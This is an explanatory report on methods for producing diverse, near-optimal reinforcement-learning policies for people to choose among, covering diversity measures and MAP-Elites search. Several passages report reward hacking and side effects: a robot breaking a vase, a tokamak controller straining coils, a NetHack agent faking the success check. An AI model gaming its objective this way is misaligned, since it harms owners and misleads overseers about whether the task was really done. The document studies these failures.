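# Finding diverse sets of competent reinforcement-learning policies for people to choose among

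## Why policies with the same return can behave differently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a numerical reward. Engineers use it to play games and to control robots and other machinery. Training normally produces one solution, the one that received the most reward. But many tasks have several good solutions, which can differ in ways that matter to the people affected. Some researchers therefore look for methods that produce a varied set of competent solutions, partly so that a person can look through them and choose.

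### States, actions, policies and returns

A reinforcement-learning problem has a set of states and a set of actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands and what it carries. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one square to the left. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

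The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the first counts as 7.29. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, researchers usually compare policies by their expected return, or value, written v(π) for a policy π.

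The value has a second form, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use throughout. Count how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. Multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, and add up the products:

v(π) = Σ r(s, a) × d(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the count for action a in state s. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 400 such counts, and the sum reduces them to one number. Very different sets of counts can give the same sum. If two squares have the same reward, an agent can replace visits to one with visits to the other, as far as the layout allows, without changing its return.

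Intensive care supplies a realistic case. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, trained four treatment policies for low blood pressure on hospital records. All four had an estimated value of about 9.33 on held-out data, against 9.29 for the clinicians' own behaviour, and yet they made different treatment choices. (These are estimates from old records; nobody treated patients with the policies.)

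Policies with similar returns can also differ in risk. *CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) uses a textbook problem in which an agent must cross a grid beside a cliff. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, learns to walk close to the edge, while another, SARSA, learns a longer and safer path. *CAMEO* treats both as optimal, which is slightly inaccurate because each step loses a point, so the longer path must score lower on any trip without a fall. "Nearly optimal" is more accurate, and it also describes most of the interesting cases.

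*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) concerns policies that imitate the same expert data and have the same observable behaviour but different internal representations. For a person deciding how a robot should act, choosing between such policies makes no difference, so "different" here means that the policies behave differently.

### The delivery robot and the vase

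Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building by either a left route or a right route, and a vase stands on the left one. The reward is 110 points for delivery minus one point per second, with no discounting. Three policies deliver the parcel.

| Policy | Route | Vase | Seconds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, steering around the vase | Intact | 12 | 98 |
| B | Right | Intact | 13 | 97 |
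| C | Left, straight through | Broken | 10 | 100 |

The reward function has no term for the vase. It is a proxy reward, meaning a written reward that stands in for what people care about and may omit part of it. The robot's owner would accept A or B but reject C. An acceptable policy is one that the responsible person would approve if they understood its behaviour, whatever its return.

An ordinary algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value, so it returns C. It may have found policies like A or B during training, but it doesn't return them. The owner gets one policy and a score of 100, and can't tell from the score that the vase was broken or that an alternative takes two seconds longer. Training again from scratch may not help, because repeated runs can produce the same strategies.

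In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and predicted that it would probably knock over a vase in its path. Small simulations have since produced this behaviour. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent without any side-effect term broke the vase, although it could have reached its goal without any irreversible action. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024), a standard Q-learning agent had to fetch a key and reach a door, with a vase deliberately placed on the shortest path. After training, it hit the vase 215 times in 300 evaluation episodes. These results show that optimisation can lead an agent to take a harmful shortcut when one exists, but they don't show how often real tasks contain one.

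### How near is near-optimal?

To say that A and B are good enough to consider, one needs a cut-off. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, call a policy near-optimal when

v(π) ≥ α v*

where v* is the value of the best policy and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. For the robot v* is 100. Setting α = 0.95 puts the floor at 95, and all three policies clear it. At α = 0.98 policy B drops out, and at α = 0.99 only C is left. The same condition appears a year earlier in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) and again in *Trajectory First* (2025), so it has become something of a convention.

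A lower α allows more policies, which leaves more room for variety. With α = 0.9 and a simple reward for standing, Zahavy and colleagues' method found ten ways for a simulated two-legged walker to stay upright. The walker stood on both legs or on either one, held the free leg forward or back, spread its legs, or stamped.

The condition depends on v*, which nobody knows beforehand, so Zahavy and colleagues train one policy on the task reward alone and use its current value as the estimate. This estimate shifts as training proceeds. Which policies pass also depends on the designer's arbitrary choice of zero for the returns. If the delivery were worth 1,010 points, the three returns would be 998, 997 and 1,000, and every policy would pass even at α = 0.99, though the robot would behave as before. With no delivery bonus, v* would be −10 and the floor at α = 0.95 would be −9.5, which no policy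 can reach.

A more serious limit is that no value of α admits A but excludes C, because C has the highest return of the three. The threshold tests only for competence at the proxy task, so acceptability has to be judged some other way.

One might hope that a proxy which omits only minor things would at least rank good policies in the right order. Skalse and colleagues show how demanding that hope is. They call two reward functions hackable if there is some pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

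J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under each reward. Suppose that the owner's full preferences take off 50 points for a broken vase. C then scores 50 and A still scores 98, so the proxy and the full reward disagree about which is better.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth one point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe by their definition, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as all the omissions together matter less than any single thing the reward includes. A reward that counts a two-second saving but omits a vase worth 50 points fails that test.

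Over the set of all policies that may choose at random, two reward functions avoid hackability only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them assigns every policy the same value. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not remove the problem. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial safe pairs of reward functions always exist, but a designer can't be sure of having written one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their hackability result describes the worst case. It shows that a bad reversal exists somewhere, but not that training will find it.

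Researchers define "reward hacking" differently. Amodei and colleagues reserve the term for clever solutions that game the objective, such as a cleaning robot switching off its camera so that it sees no mess, and they class the vase example as a negative side effect. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both.

### Why designers cannot list every omission

If the reward subtracts 50 points for breaking the vase, ordinary training produces A. The same fix works for any omission that somebody thinks of in time. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. A blanket penalty for breaking things is too crude, because some tasks require breaking something. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018)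 observes that a robot can avoid a vase by taking a little more time to walk around it, but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs.

Testing may not reveal the difference either. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. She never considers lava, and the terrain she has in mind contains none, so adding a lava penalty to the reward would not change the robot's behaviour there. The difference appears only after deployment, when the robot encounters lava and drives into it.

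*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 documented cases from the work of over 100 researchers. In the case most relevant here, a team trained a controller to hold plasma steady inside a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, which astonished the physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center. However, it relied partly on coils meant for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said no human engineer would have used those coils that way. The physicists asked the team not to run that strategy again because they feared something would break.

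The team then took the coils away from the controller and retrained it. The new controller also held the plasma, this time without straining the machine. So an acceptable policy had existed all along, but the first training run had given no sign of it. The physicists knew the constraint so well that nobody had written it down, and they recognised the problem once they saw what the controller did. This account rests on an interview with a participant. It does not give the return of either controller, so it is unclear whether the gentler one would have cleared a threshold such as α = 0.95.

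A second case shows that a list of omissions can go out of date. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate. When the team examined its play, they found that the agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate. Hallucination makes monsters change their appearance at random, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the success check. Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, so a designer who had patched every known exploit would still have missed it.

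### Four uses for a set of policies

Researchers want sets of policies for quite different purposes, and evidence for one purpose does not automatically carry over to another.

In exploration, the set is used during training, whether or not a person ever looks at it. A clumsy behaviour with a poor return is worth keeping because it can be a stepping stone to a good one. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for walking gaits that, for this reason, rewarded a simulated humanoid for movements it had not made before.

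Robustness matters when conditions change after training. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that an ensemble, several policies that jointly decide each action, can outperform its individual members under such a change. This can happen even when the policies behaved identically in the original conditions.

In automatic selection, a program tries out the policies and keeps one. Zahavy and colleagues altered their simulated walker and its surroundings, for instance by disabling two joints at intervals. They ran each of ten policies ten times, kept the one that performed best and tested it on 40 further runs. Under the larger changes, the diverse set earned 1.5 to 2 times the reward of a single policy trained in the ordinary way. This is good evidence that variety helps a machine cope with damage, but it isn't evidence about the vase example, because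 the program selects by the proxy reward and would therefore pick C over A and B.

A person choosing among policies can use knowledge that the reward lacks. Masood and Doshi-Velez give the example of a clinician who learns that several small doses of a drug and one large dose perform about equally well, and who knows whether this patient will remember to take the small ones. Operations researchers have long argued on similar grounds for generating alternatives to an optimal plan. The rest of this report is about choice by a person, which needs its own evidence. Masood and Doshi-Velez scored their collections on return and on the similarity of the policies' trajectories. Those scores show what the algorithm found, but not what a clinician would do with the policies. That is harder to establish when the collection (everything the algorithm returns) is too large to inspect and the person sees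 only a small menu drawn from it.

Three families of methods produce such collections. Quality-diversity search describes each policy by a few numbers, such as its final position or its gait, and keeps an archive of the best policy found for each kind of behaviour. Skill discovery trains one shared policy that takes a code as an extra input, so that different codes produce distinguishable behaviours, called skills. Reinforcement learning with a diversity term or constraint either adds a reward bonus for differing from the other policies in the set, or maximises the differences among policies that all have a return of at least α v*.

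## How the difference between policies is measured

A person can see that policies A and B in the delivery example take different routes, but an algorithm searching for different policies needs a number that measures the difference. Researchers have computed such numbers from the network's weights, the actions it picks, short summaries of behaviour, and complete records of what the agent does. With each method, the designer's choices determine whether A, which spares the vase, counts as different from C, which breaks it.

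### Parameters and actions

The crudest comparison uses a policy's parameters, the numerical weights of the neural network that computes it. The designer treats each network's weights as a vector and measures the distance between the two vectors. This requires choosing only the network's layout and the type of distance, but the result is a poor measure of how differently the policies behave. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes many weights without changing the policy's actions. Masood and Doshi-Velez object to parameter-based diversity for this reason, especially in networks with far more weights than they need.

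Comparing what two policies do in the same state is more informative. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents each policy as a table of action probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each action, and measures the difference between two policies as the distance between their tables. For policies that never randomise, this is close to counting the states in which they choose different actions. The tables include states that neither policy ever reaches, so two robots can drive exactly the same path even though the distance between their policies is greater than zero.

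Large problems have too many states for a full table. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, give the general form of the alternatives:

D(π, π′) = average over states s drawn from q of δ(π(·|s), π′(·|s))

The designer chooses q, which sets the weight of each state, and δ, which compares two sets of action probabilities. One option for δ is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If two policies can only turn left or right in a state, and they turn left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, their total variation in that state is 0.3. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) lists the average total variation over sampled states among the measures already in use. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the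 first policy sometimes takes an action that the second never takes.

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy by a "behavioural embedding", a vector of its actions in a finite sample of states. They chose the states at random and report that the embedding was not overly sensitive to how they chose them. The choice could matter a great deal in the delivery example, because A and C act differently only near the vase. If the sample misses those few squares, the two policies' vectors are identical.

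### Behaviour descriptors and expected features

Quality-diversity search records a few numbers for each policy, called behaviour descriptors, which can describe, for example, the pattern of a walking robot's foot contacts. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) note in *AutoQD* that foot contacts can separate walking, jumping and hopping. They also note, however, that designing such a descriptor requires domain knowledge and limits the search to the kinds of variation its designer chose.

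*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) mentions several possible summaries of a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode), including the final state, the full list of actions and the total reward. For the delivery robot, the final position puts A, B and C at distance 0 from one another, because all three end at the same door. The total rewards are 98, 97 and 100, so by that measure A is closer to B than to C. A descriptor that records only the route treats A and C as the same.

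Expected features are averages of quantities that the designer measures along the way. Write φ(s, a) for the list of features of a state and action, and d(s, a), as before, for how often the policy takes action a in state s. Then

ψ(π) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

and the squared distance between two policies is

‖ψ(π) − ψ(π′)‖² = Σᵢ (ψᵢ(π) − ψᵢ(π′))²

where i runs over the features. In their simulated bodies, Zahavy and colleagues used the positions and velocities of the joints.

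The expected features are called successor features when d discounts later visits, although *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* uses the name for an undiscounted long-run average. The long-run average describes what a policy does once it has settled into a routine. This suits walking, but a single collision barely changes an average over an endless run.

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected features, w · ψ(π). Two policies with equal expected features therefore have the same value under every reward of that form. More generally, the values of any two policies differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their expected features. If the reward also depends on a quantity that isn't among the features, policies with equal expected features can have different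 values.

### The distance between A and C

Suppose two features are recorded once per delivery. The first is 1 if the robot went left, and the second is 1 if it went right. A and C both have features (1, 0), and B has (0, 1). The squared distance from A to C is 0, and the squared distance from A to B is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2.

A third feature, equal to 1 if the vase is broken, turns the vectors into A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (1, 0, 1). The designer can multiply that feature by 3 to give it more weight.

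| Features | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left, right, vase | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Left, right, 3 × vase | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The three policies are the same in every row. In the first row, an algorithm that selects two well-separated policies would not favor A and B over C and B. In the last row, breaking the vase matters more than the choice of route. The factor of 3 becomes a factor of 9 because the distance is squared.

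The choice of units affects the distance just as deliberate weights do. Suppose the third feature is instead delivery time, which is 12 seconds for A, 13 for B and 10 for C. The squared distance is 4 from A to C and 3 from A to B, so A and C are further apart by this measure, although no feature records the vase. If the designer measures time in minutes, the squared distance drops to about 0.001 from A to C and about 2 from A to B.

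### Occupancy measures and kernels

The designer can avoid picking features by comparing the counts d(s, a) themselves. Scaled so that they add up to 1, they form the policy's occupancy measure:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t)

The occupancy measure d(s, a) describes a policy much more fully. Dividing it by the total for state s gives the probability of each action there, so in a fully observed problem it determines what the policy does in every state the policy reaches. Zahavy and colleagues point out that it is also a special case of expected features, with one feature for each state–action pair that is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

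The designer must still choose the discount factor, what a "state" records, and how to measure the distance between occupancy measures. If the state records only the robot's position, the occupancy measure includes the robot's path through a vase but not the broken vase. The plain squared distance treats any two grid cells as equally different, so a path shifted by one cell can count as just as different from the original as a path through another corridor.

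A kernel brings nearness back in. It is a formula that takes two items and returns their similarity. The popular Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

gives 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ, which the designer picks, sets how quickly it falls.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel to compare two probability distributions p and q:

MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

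Here x and x′ are independent samples from p, y and y′ are independent samples from q, and E means the average. The first and last terms are the average similarity within each policy's samples, and the middle term is the similarity between the two policies' samples. The result is zero if samples from different policies resemble each other as much as samples from the same policy do. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

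The width matters as much as the vase weight did. Suppose we compare the policies only at the moment when the robot draws level with the vase. Policy C puts the robot on the vase's spot, A puts it half a metre to one side, and B puts it ten metres from where A does. Each policy puts the robot in the same place every time, so the MMD² between any two policies reduces to 2 − 2k.

| Kernel width | MMD² from A to C | MMD² from A to B |
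|---|---|---|
| 0.2 metres | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 5 metres | 0.01 | 1.73 |

With the narrow kernel, a swerve counts for almost as much as a different route. With the wide one it practically vanishes.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is closely related to expected features because it equals the distance between two average feature vectors. The kernel determines the features, and a Gaussian kernel gives infinitely many. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis approximate these with finitely many cosine waves with random frequencies, and average the waves over the states and actions each policy visits. They prove that the Euclidean distance between the averages approaches the true MMD as the number of samples and waves grows.

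The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is instead the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. At the moment beside the vase, it is 0.5 metres from A to C and 10 metres from A to B. Fu and colleagues recommend measures of this general kind, which average a function of the distance between states that the two policies visit. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) relates the earth mover's distance between occupancy measures to the difference in return. If similar states and actions have similar rewards, policies that are close by this measure have similar returns. The designer must still define the distance between states, which includes deciding how many metres of detour to treat as equivalent to a broken vase.

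### Whole trajectories

Occupancy measures don't record which events happen in the same episode. For example, a robot might make two identical deliveries per episode, each through one of two corridors. One policy chooses a corridor by coin toss at the start and uses it for both trips, which requires memory. Another tosses a coin before each trip. Both policies use each corridor equally often on each trip, so they have the same occupancy measure, but only the second ever uses both corridors in one episode. An owner who wants at least one corridor left undisturbed in each episode would prefer the first.

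The richest comparison therefore uses the whole distribution over trajectories. Masood and Doshi-Velez compare these distributions with MMD. They stack the states and actions of an episode into one vector and compare vectors with a Gaussian kernel, whose width they set to 1 in their experiments. The designer can restrict the comparison to states or to actions. When two trajectories differ in length, Masood and Doshi-Velez cut the longer one to the length of the shorter. C finishes in 10 seconds, so a comparison of A with C would drop the last two seconds of A's trip.

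Total variation between trajectory distributions leaves nothing out. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, such as "the vase breaks" or "the robot passes the window twice". Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, uses a standard identity to give it a practical meaning. Let a utility U assign each possible trajectory a number between 0 and 1. Then

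max over U of |E_π[U] − E_π′[U]| = TV(P_π, P_π′)

where P_π is the distribution over trajectories under π. The largest gap that any such utility can show between two policies equals their total variation. To reach it, set U to 1 on every trajectory that is more likely under the first policy and to 0 on the rest.

A policy that behaves like A in nine deliveries out of ten but breaks the vase in the tenth has a total variation distance of 0.1 from A. The two policies' average scores can therefore differ by at most 0.1 on any safety score, success test or preference measured from 0 to 1, including measures that nobody has devised yet.

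This completeness makes total variation hard to estimate from samples. A robot with four possible moves at each of 12 steps has over 16 million action sequences, and in a continuous world no two recorded trips match exactly. Total variation also ignores how similar two different trips are. If the robot and the building are fully predictable, A is at the maximum distance of 1 from C, from B, and from a copy of itself that drives one centimetre further left.

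Measures that take less computation summarise trajectories, and many different trajectories share the same summary. Suppose one policy always produces one trajectory, and another policy always produces a different trajectory with the same summary. The distance between their summaries is 0, but the total variation distance between the policies is 1, and some utility function would rate them at opposite extremes. Every summary therefore loses a difference that somebody could care about. A Gaussian kernel over full trajectories avoids distances of exactly 0 between such policies, but it can make the distance too small for any algorithm to detect.

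Comparing two policies' actions can also limit how much their whole trajectories differ. Yu shows that if the policies' action probabilities differ by a total variation of at most ε at every point either could reach, their trajectory distributions differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ over T steps. With ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.11 after 12 steps and 0.63 after 100. An average difference over a sample of states doesn't guarantee this limit, because the policies may differ sharply in a state outside the sample.

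### From pairs to a score for the whole set

All of these distances compare two policies. To judge a set of n policies, researchers combine the pairwise distances dᵢⱼ into one score. The simplest is the mean:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs

Another score uses only each policy's distance to its closest neighbour:

nearest-neighbour score = Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ dᵢⱼ

Zahavy and colleagues maximise half this sum, using squared distances between expected features. Masood and Doshi-Velez train policies one after another and likewise compare each new policy with the most similar earlier one.

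The mean pairwise distance and the nearest-neighbour score can rank the same two sets in opposite orders. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares four points at 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a line with four points at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If each position is how far to the right a robot crosses the building, the first set has two copies of each extreme route and the second has four distinct routes. In the first set, four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.67. In the second, three pairs are at 1/3, two at 2/3 and one at 1, so the mean is lower, at 0.56, even though this set has no duplicates. The nearest-neighbour score is 0 for the first set and 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 for the second.

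Even without exact copies, a clustered set can have a higher mean distance than the evenly spaced set. For example, the points 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 form two tight clusters and have a higher mean distance, 0.63, but their nearest-neighbour score is only 0.4.

Parker-Holder and colleagues instead score a set of policies by the determinant of a square table K, which holds the similarity between every pair of policies and has 1s along the diagonal. For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no similarity. For larger sets, it reflects the volume spanned by the policies' feature vectors, which is zero if any two policies are identical. The Vendi score uses the same table. It equals exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n and n is the number of policies, and can be read as an effective number of distinct policies.

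| Score | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 0 | 1.33 |
| Determinant, Gaussian kernel of width 1/3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Vendi score, same kernel | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity score on a set of fixed size. The score should rise when any pairwise distance increases, rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and change only slightly when distances change slightly. None of the existing scores they reviewed meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but these take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proves that another score meets all three for points in Euclidean space, such as vectors of expected features.

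Skill-discovery methods score a set by mutual information, which is roughly how well one can tell from the visited states which skill is running. Quality-diversity algorithms divide the behaviour descriptor's range into an archive of cells and measure coverage, the share of cells that contain a policy. With four equal cells between 0 and 1, the duplicated set covers two and the evenly spaced set covers all four.

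The QD-score adds up the returns of all the policies in the archive. If every policy in the four-point example returns 95, the duplicated set scores 190 and the evenly spaced one 380. The score combines quality with variety, so ten policies that return 50 score the same as five that return 100. It also requires positive returns, because adding a policy with a negative return to an empty cell would lower the score.

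The designer chooses how many cells there are and what each one represents. With one cell for the left route and one for the right, C replaces A in the left cell because its return is 100 rather than 98. The archive then holds B and C, with a coverage of 100% and a QD-score of 197. If each route instead has one cell for an intact vase and another for a broken one, the archive keeps A, B and C. The QD-score rises to 295, but coverage falls to 75% because no policy takes the right-hand route and breaks the vase.

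## Quality-diversity search: keeping the best policy of each behavioural kind

Quality-diversity search keeps an archive divided into cells, one for each kind of behaviour, and tries to fill each cell with the best possible policy. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes randomly altered copies of existing solutions and keeps the more promising ones. The earliest form of the idea ignored performance.

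### From novelty search to local competition

Researchers call a task deceptive when following the reward leads away from the solution. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (Boldi and Spector, 2023) discusses the standard example, a maze where the most direct way towards the goal leads into a trap. A robot that always tries to reduce its distance to the goal gets stuck there. Novelty search, by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the goal when selecting candidates. It favours those whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced, and it stops when one happens to solve the task.

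Searching for novelty alone does not reward a policy for performing well. Lehman and Stanley (2011) therefore introduced novelty search with local competition, which scores each candidate on its distance from its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour and on its performance relative to those 15. A delivery robot that takes the right-hand route then competes mainly with others on that route, so faster robots on the left do not eliminate it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, retell the argument with animals, pointing out that racing butterflies against bears would not find the fastest animal of each kind.

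Mouret and Clune found this algorithm hard to predict. It still compares local scores across the whole population, so the search spends less effort on a policy that narrowly beats its neighbours than on one elsewhere that beats its own by a wide margin. A candidate's neighbours also change during the search. Early on, when there are few candidates, the 15 nearest may behave quite differently from it. Mouret and Clune replaced the shifting neighbourhoods with fixed cells.

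### MAP-Elites step by step

Their algorithm is called MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. An elite is the best solution found so far for its cell.

The designer picks a performance measure, which here is the return, and a few behaviour descriptors. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals produces a grid of cells. The algorithm generates some random policies, runs each one, and stores it in the cell that matches its behaviour. In each later iteration, it picks an occupied cell at random, copies the policy there, and randomly changes the copy's parameters. It then runs the copy to measure its return and descriptors. If the cell that matches the copy's behaviour is empty or holds a policy with a lower return, the algorithm stores the copy there, replacing any existing policy. Otherwise it deletes the copy.

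Suppose the designer of the delivery robot chooses two descriptors, the route and the smallest distance between the robot and any object it passes. Splitting the distance at 20 centimetres into "close" and "wide" gives a grid of four cells. The return is again 110 minus the number of seconds.

| Step | Candidate | Its cell | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random policy | Right, wide | 70 | Takes the empty cell |
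| 2 | Random policy | Left, wide | 75 | Takes the empty cell |
| 3 | Copy from left, wide | Left, wide | 90 | Replaces the 75 |
| 4 | Copy from right, wide | Right, wide | 65 | Deleted |
| 5 | Copy from left, wide | Left, close | 100 | Takes the empty cell (policy C) |
| 6 | Copy from left, close | Left, wide | 98 | Replaces the 90 (policy A) |
| 7 | Copy from right, wide | Right, wide | 97 | Replaces the 70 (policy B) |

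The archive now holds all three policies. It keeps A even though C has a higher return, because the two are in different cells and so are never compared.

At step 6, policy A descends from C, which belongs to a different cell. Mouret and Clune think such moves between cells explain much of the algorithm's success. When they traced ancestry in one of their experiments, most elites came from parents in nearby cells, but the full lineages of four elites crossed large parts of the grid. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

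The fourth cell, for squeezing past objects on the right, is still empty. Either no such policy exists or the search hasn't found one, and the archive doesn't show which. A policy that fills a cell isn't necessarily competent. If the search had stopped after step 5, the archive would have held policies with returns of 70, 90 and 100, and only C would have passed the near-optimality threshold at α = 0.95. MAP-Elites has no such threshold, so anyone who wants only near-optimal policies must remove the others afterwards.

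The number of cells grows quickly with the number of descriptors. With ten intervals per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. A later variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, lets the designer set the number of cells and divides the descriptor space into that many regions.

In Mouret and Clune's main test, the candidates were neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel artificial retina. The descriptors were a network's total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules, on a grid of 512 by 512 cells. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites beat novelty search with local competition, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and random sampling on coverage, on the best single solution, and on two measures of the quality of solutions in the cells. Its win over the ordinary algorithm on the best single solution is surprising, since that was all the ordinary algorithm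 was designed to optimise. Mouret and Clune suggest that the retina task is deceptive. They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all its experiments, so the margins deserve less weight than the algorithm, which became the basis for most later work.

### Policies that were lucky once

MAP-Elites runs each candidate once and uses that run to score it and assign it to a cell. If the environment is random, a mediocre policy can take a cell after one lucky run and keep it over better policies whose runs were typical. It may also be in the wrong cell, because its behaviour on that run was unusual.

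Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, tested archives of policies for simulated walking robots whose joints start in random positions. They ran every policy in each final archive 50 more times, then rebuilt the archive using each policy's average return and behaviour. Every algorithm's QD-score fell, and on three of the four robots, plain MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its score than almost all the alternatives.

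Running each candidate ten times before adding it to the archive reduces the loss but slows the search considerably. It is safer to rerun the policies of interest before comparing them than to rely on the returns and behaviours recorded in the archive.

### Why random mutation struggles with large networks

The networks that controlled these robots had about 20,000 parameters, which is small by current standards but too many for random mutation to work well. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.007 for n = 20,000. A small random step therefore typically changes the return by less than 1% as much as a step of the same length in the best direction, and about half of all random steps lower it.

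CMA-MAP-Elites tries to learn which directions of parameter change have helped, using a table that relates every parameter to every other. For 20,000 parameters, this table has about 400 million entries. In Flageat and colleagues' tests, CMA-MAP-Elites was the only algorithm that failed to reach a million evaluations in three days on 32 processor cores.

Reinforcement learning can guide the search more efficiently. Many of its algorithms train a second network, the critic, which estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. The critic shows how to adjust a policy's actions to raise its estimated return, and calculus then gives a direction in which to change all 20,000 parameters at once, called the policy gradient.

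PGA-MAP-Elites, which Nilsson and Cully introduced in 2021, keeps the MAP-Elites loop and changes only how it produces new candidates. It makes half of them by mutation, combining two parents x₁ and x₂ from the archive:

x′ = x₁ + σ₁ε + σ₂η(x₂ − x₁)

where ε is a random vector, η is a random number, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the sizes of the changes. The other half start as copies of archived policies and take a series of steps along the policy gradient. The critic learns from a store of everything that earlier candidates did, including failures, so the extra guidance doesn't require extra runs.

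Flageat and colleagues compared PGA-MAP-Elites with five other algorithms on four simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". The return rewarded forward progress and staying upright and penalised energy use. The descriptors were the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and the archives had between 1,000 and 1,296 cells. Over 20 runs of a million evaluated policies each, PGA-MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score on every robot. The search for variety did not reduce the best return on these tasks. The best policy from PGA-MAP-Elites matched the best one from TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the half-cheetah and the ant, and beat it on the walker and the hopper.

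The gradient was essential only early in the search, for finding regions with high returns. Later, mutation was enough to spread policies from those regions across the grid.

### Aiming the gradient at a behaviour

The critic in PGA-MAP-Elites estimates only return, so its gradient improves limping and hopping gaits in the same way and may turn both into whichever gait has the highest return. Several methods also include information about behaviour in the gradient.

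*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) uses one gradient to raise the return and another to raise novelty, measured state by state. This method did poorly in Flageat and colleagues' comparison. They point out that adding up the novelty of single states may not capture how novel the whole behaviour is.

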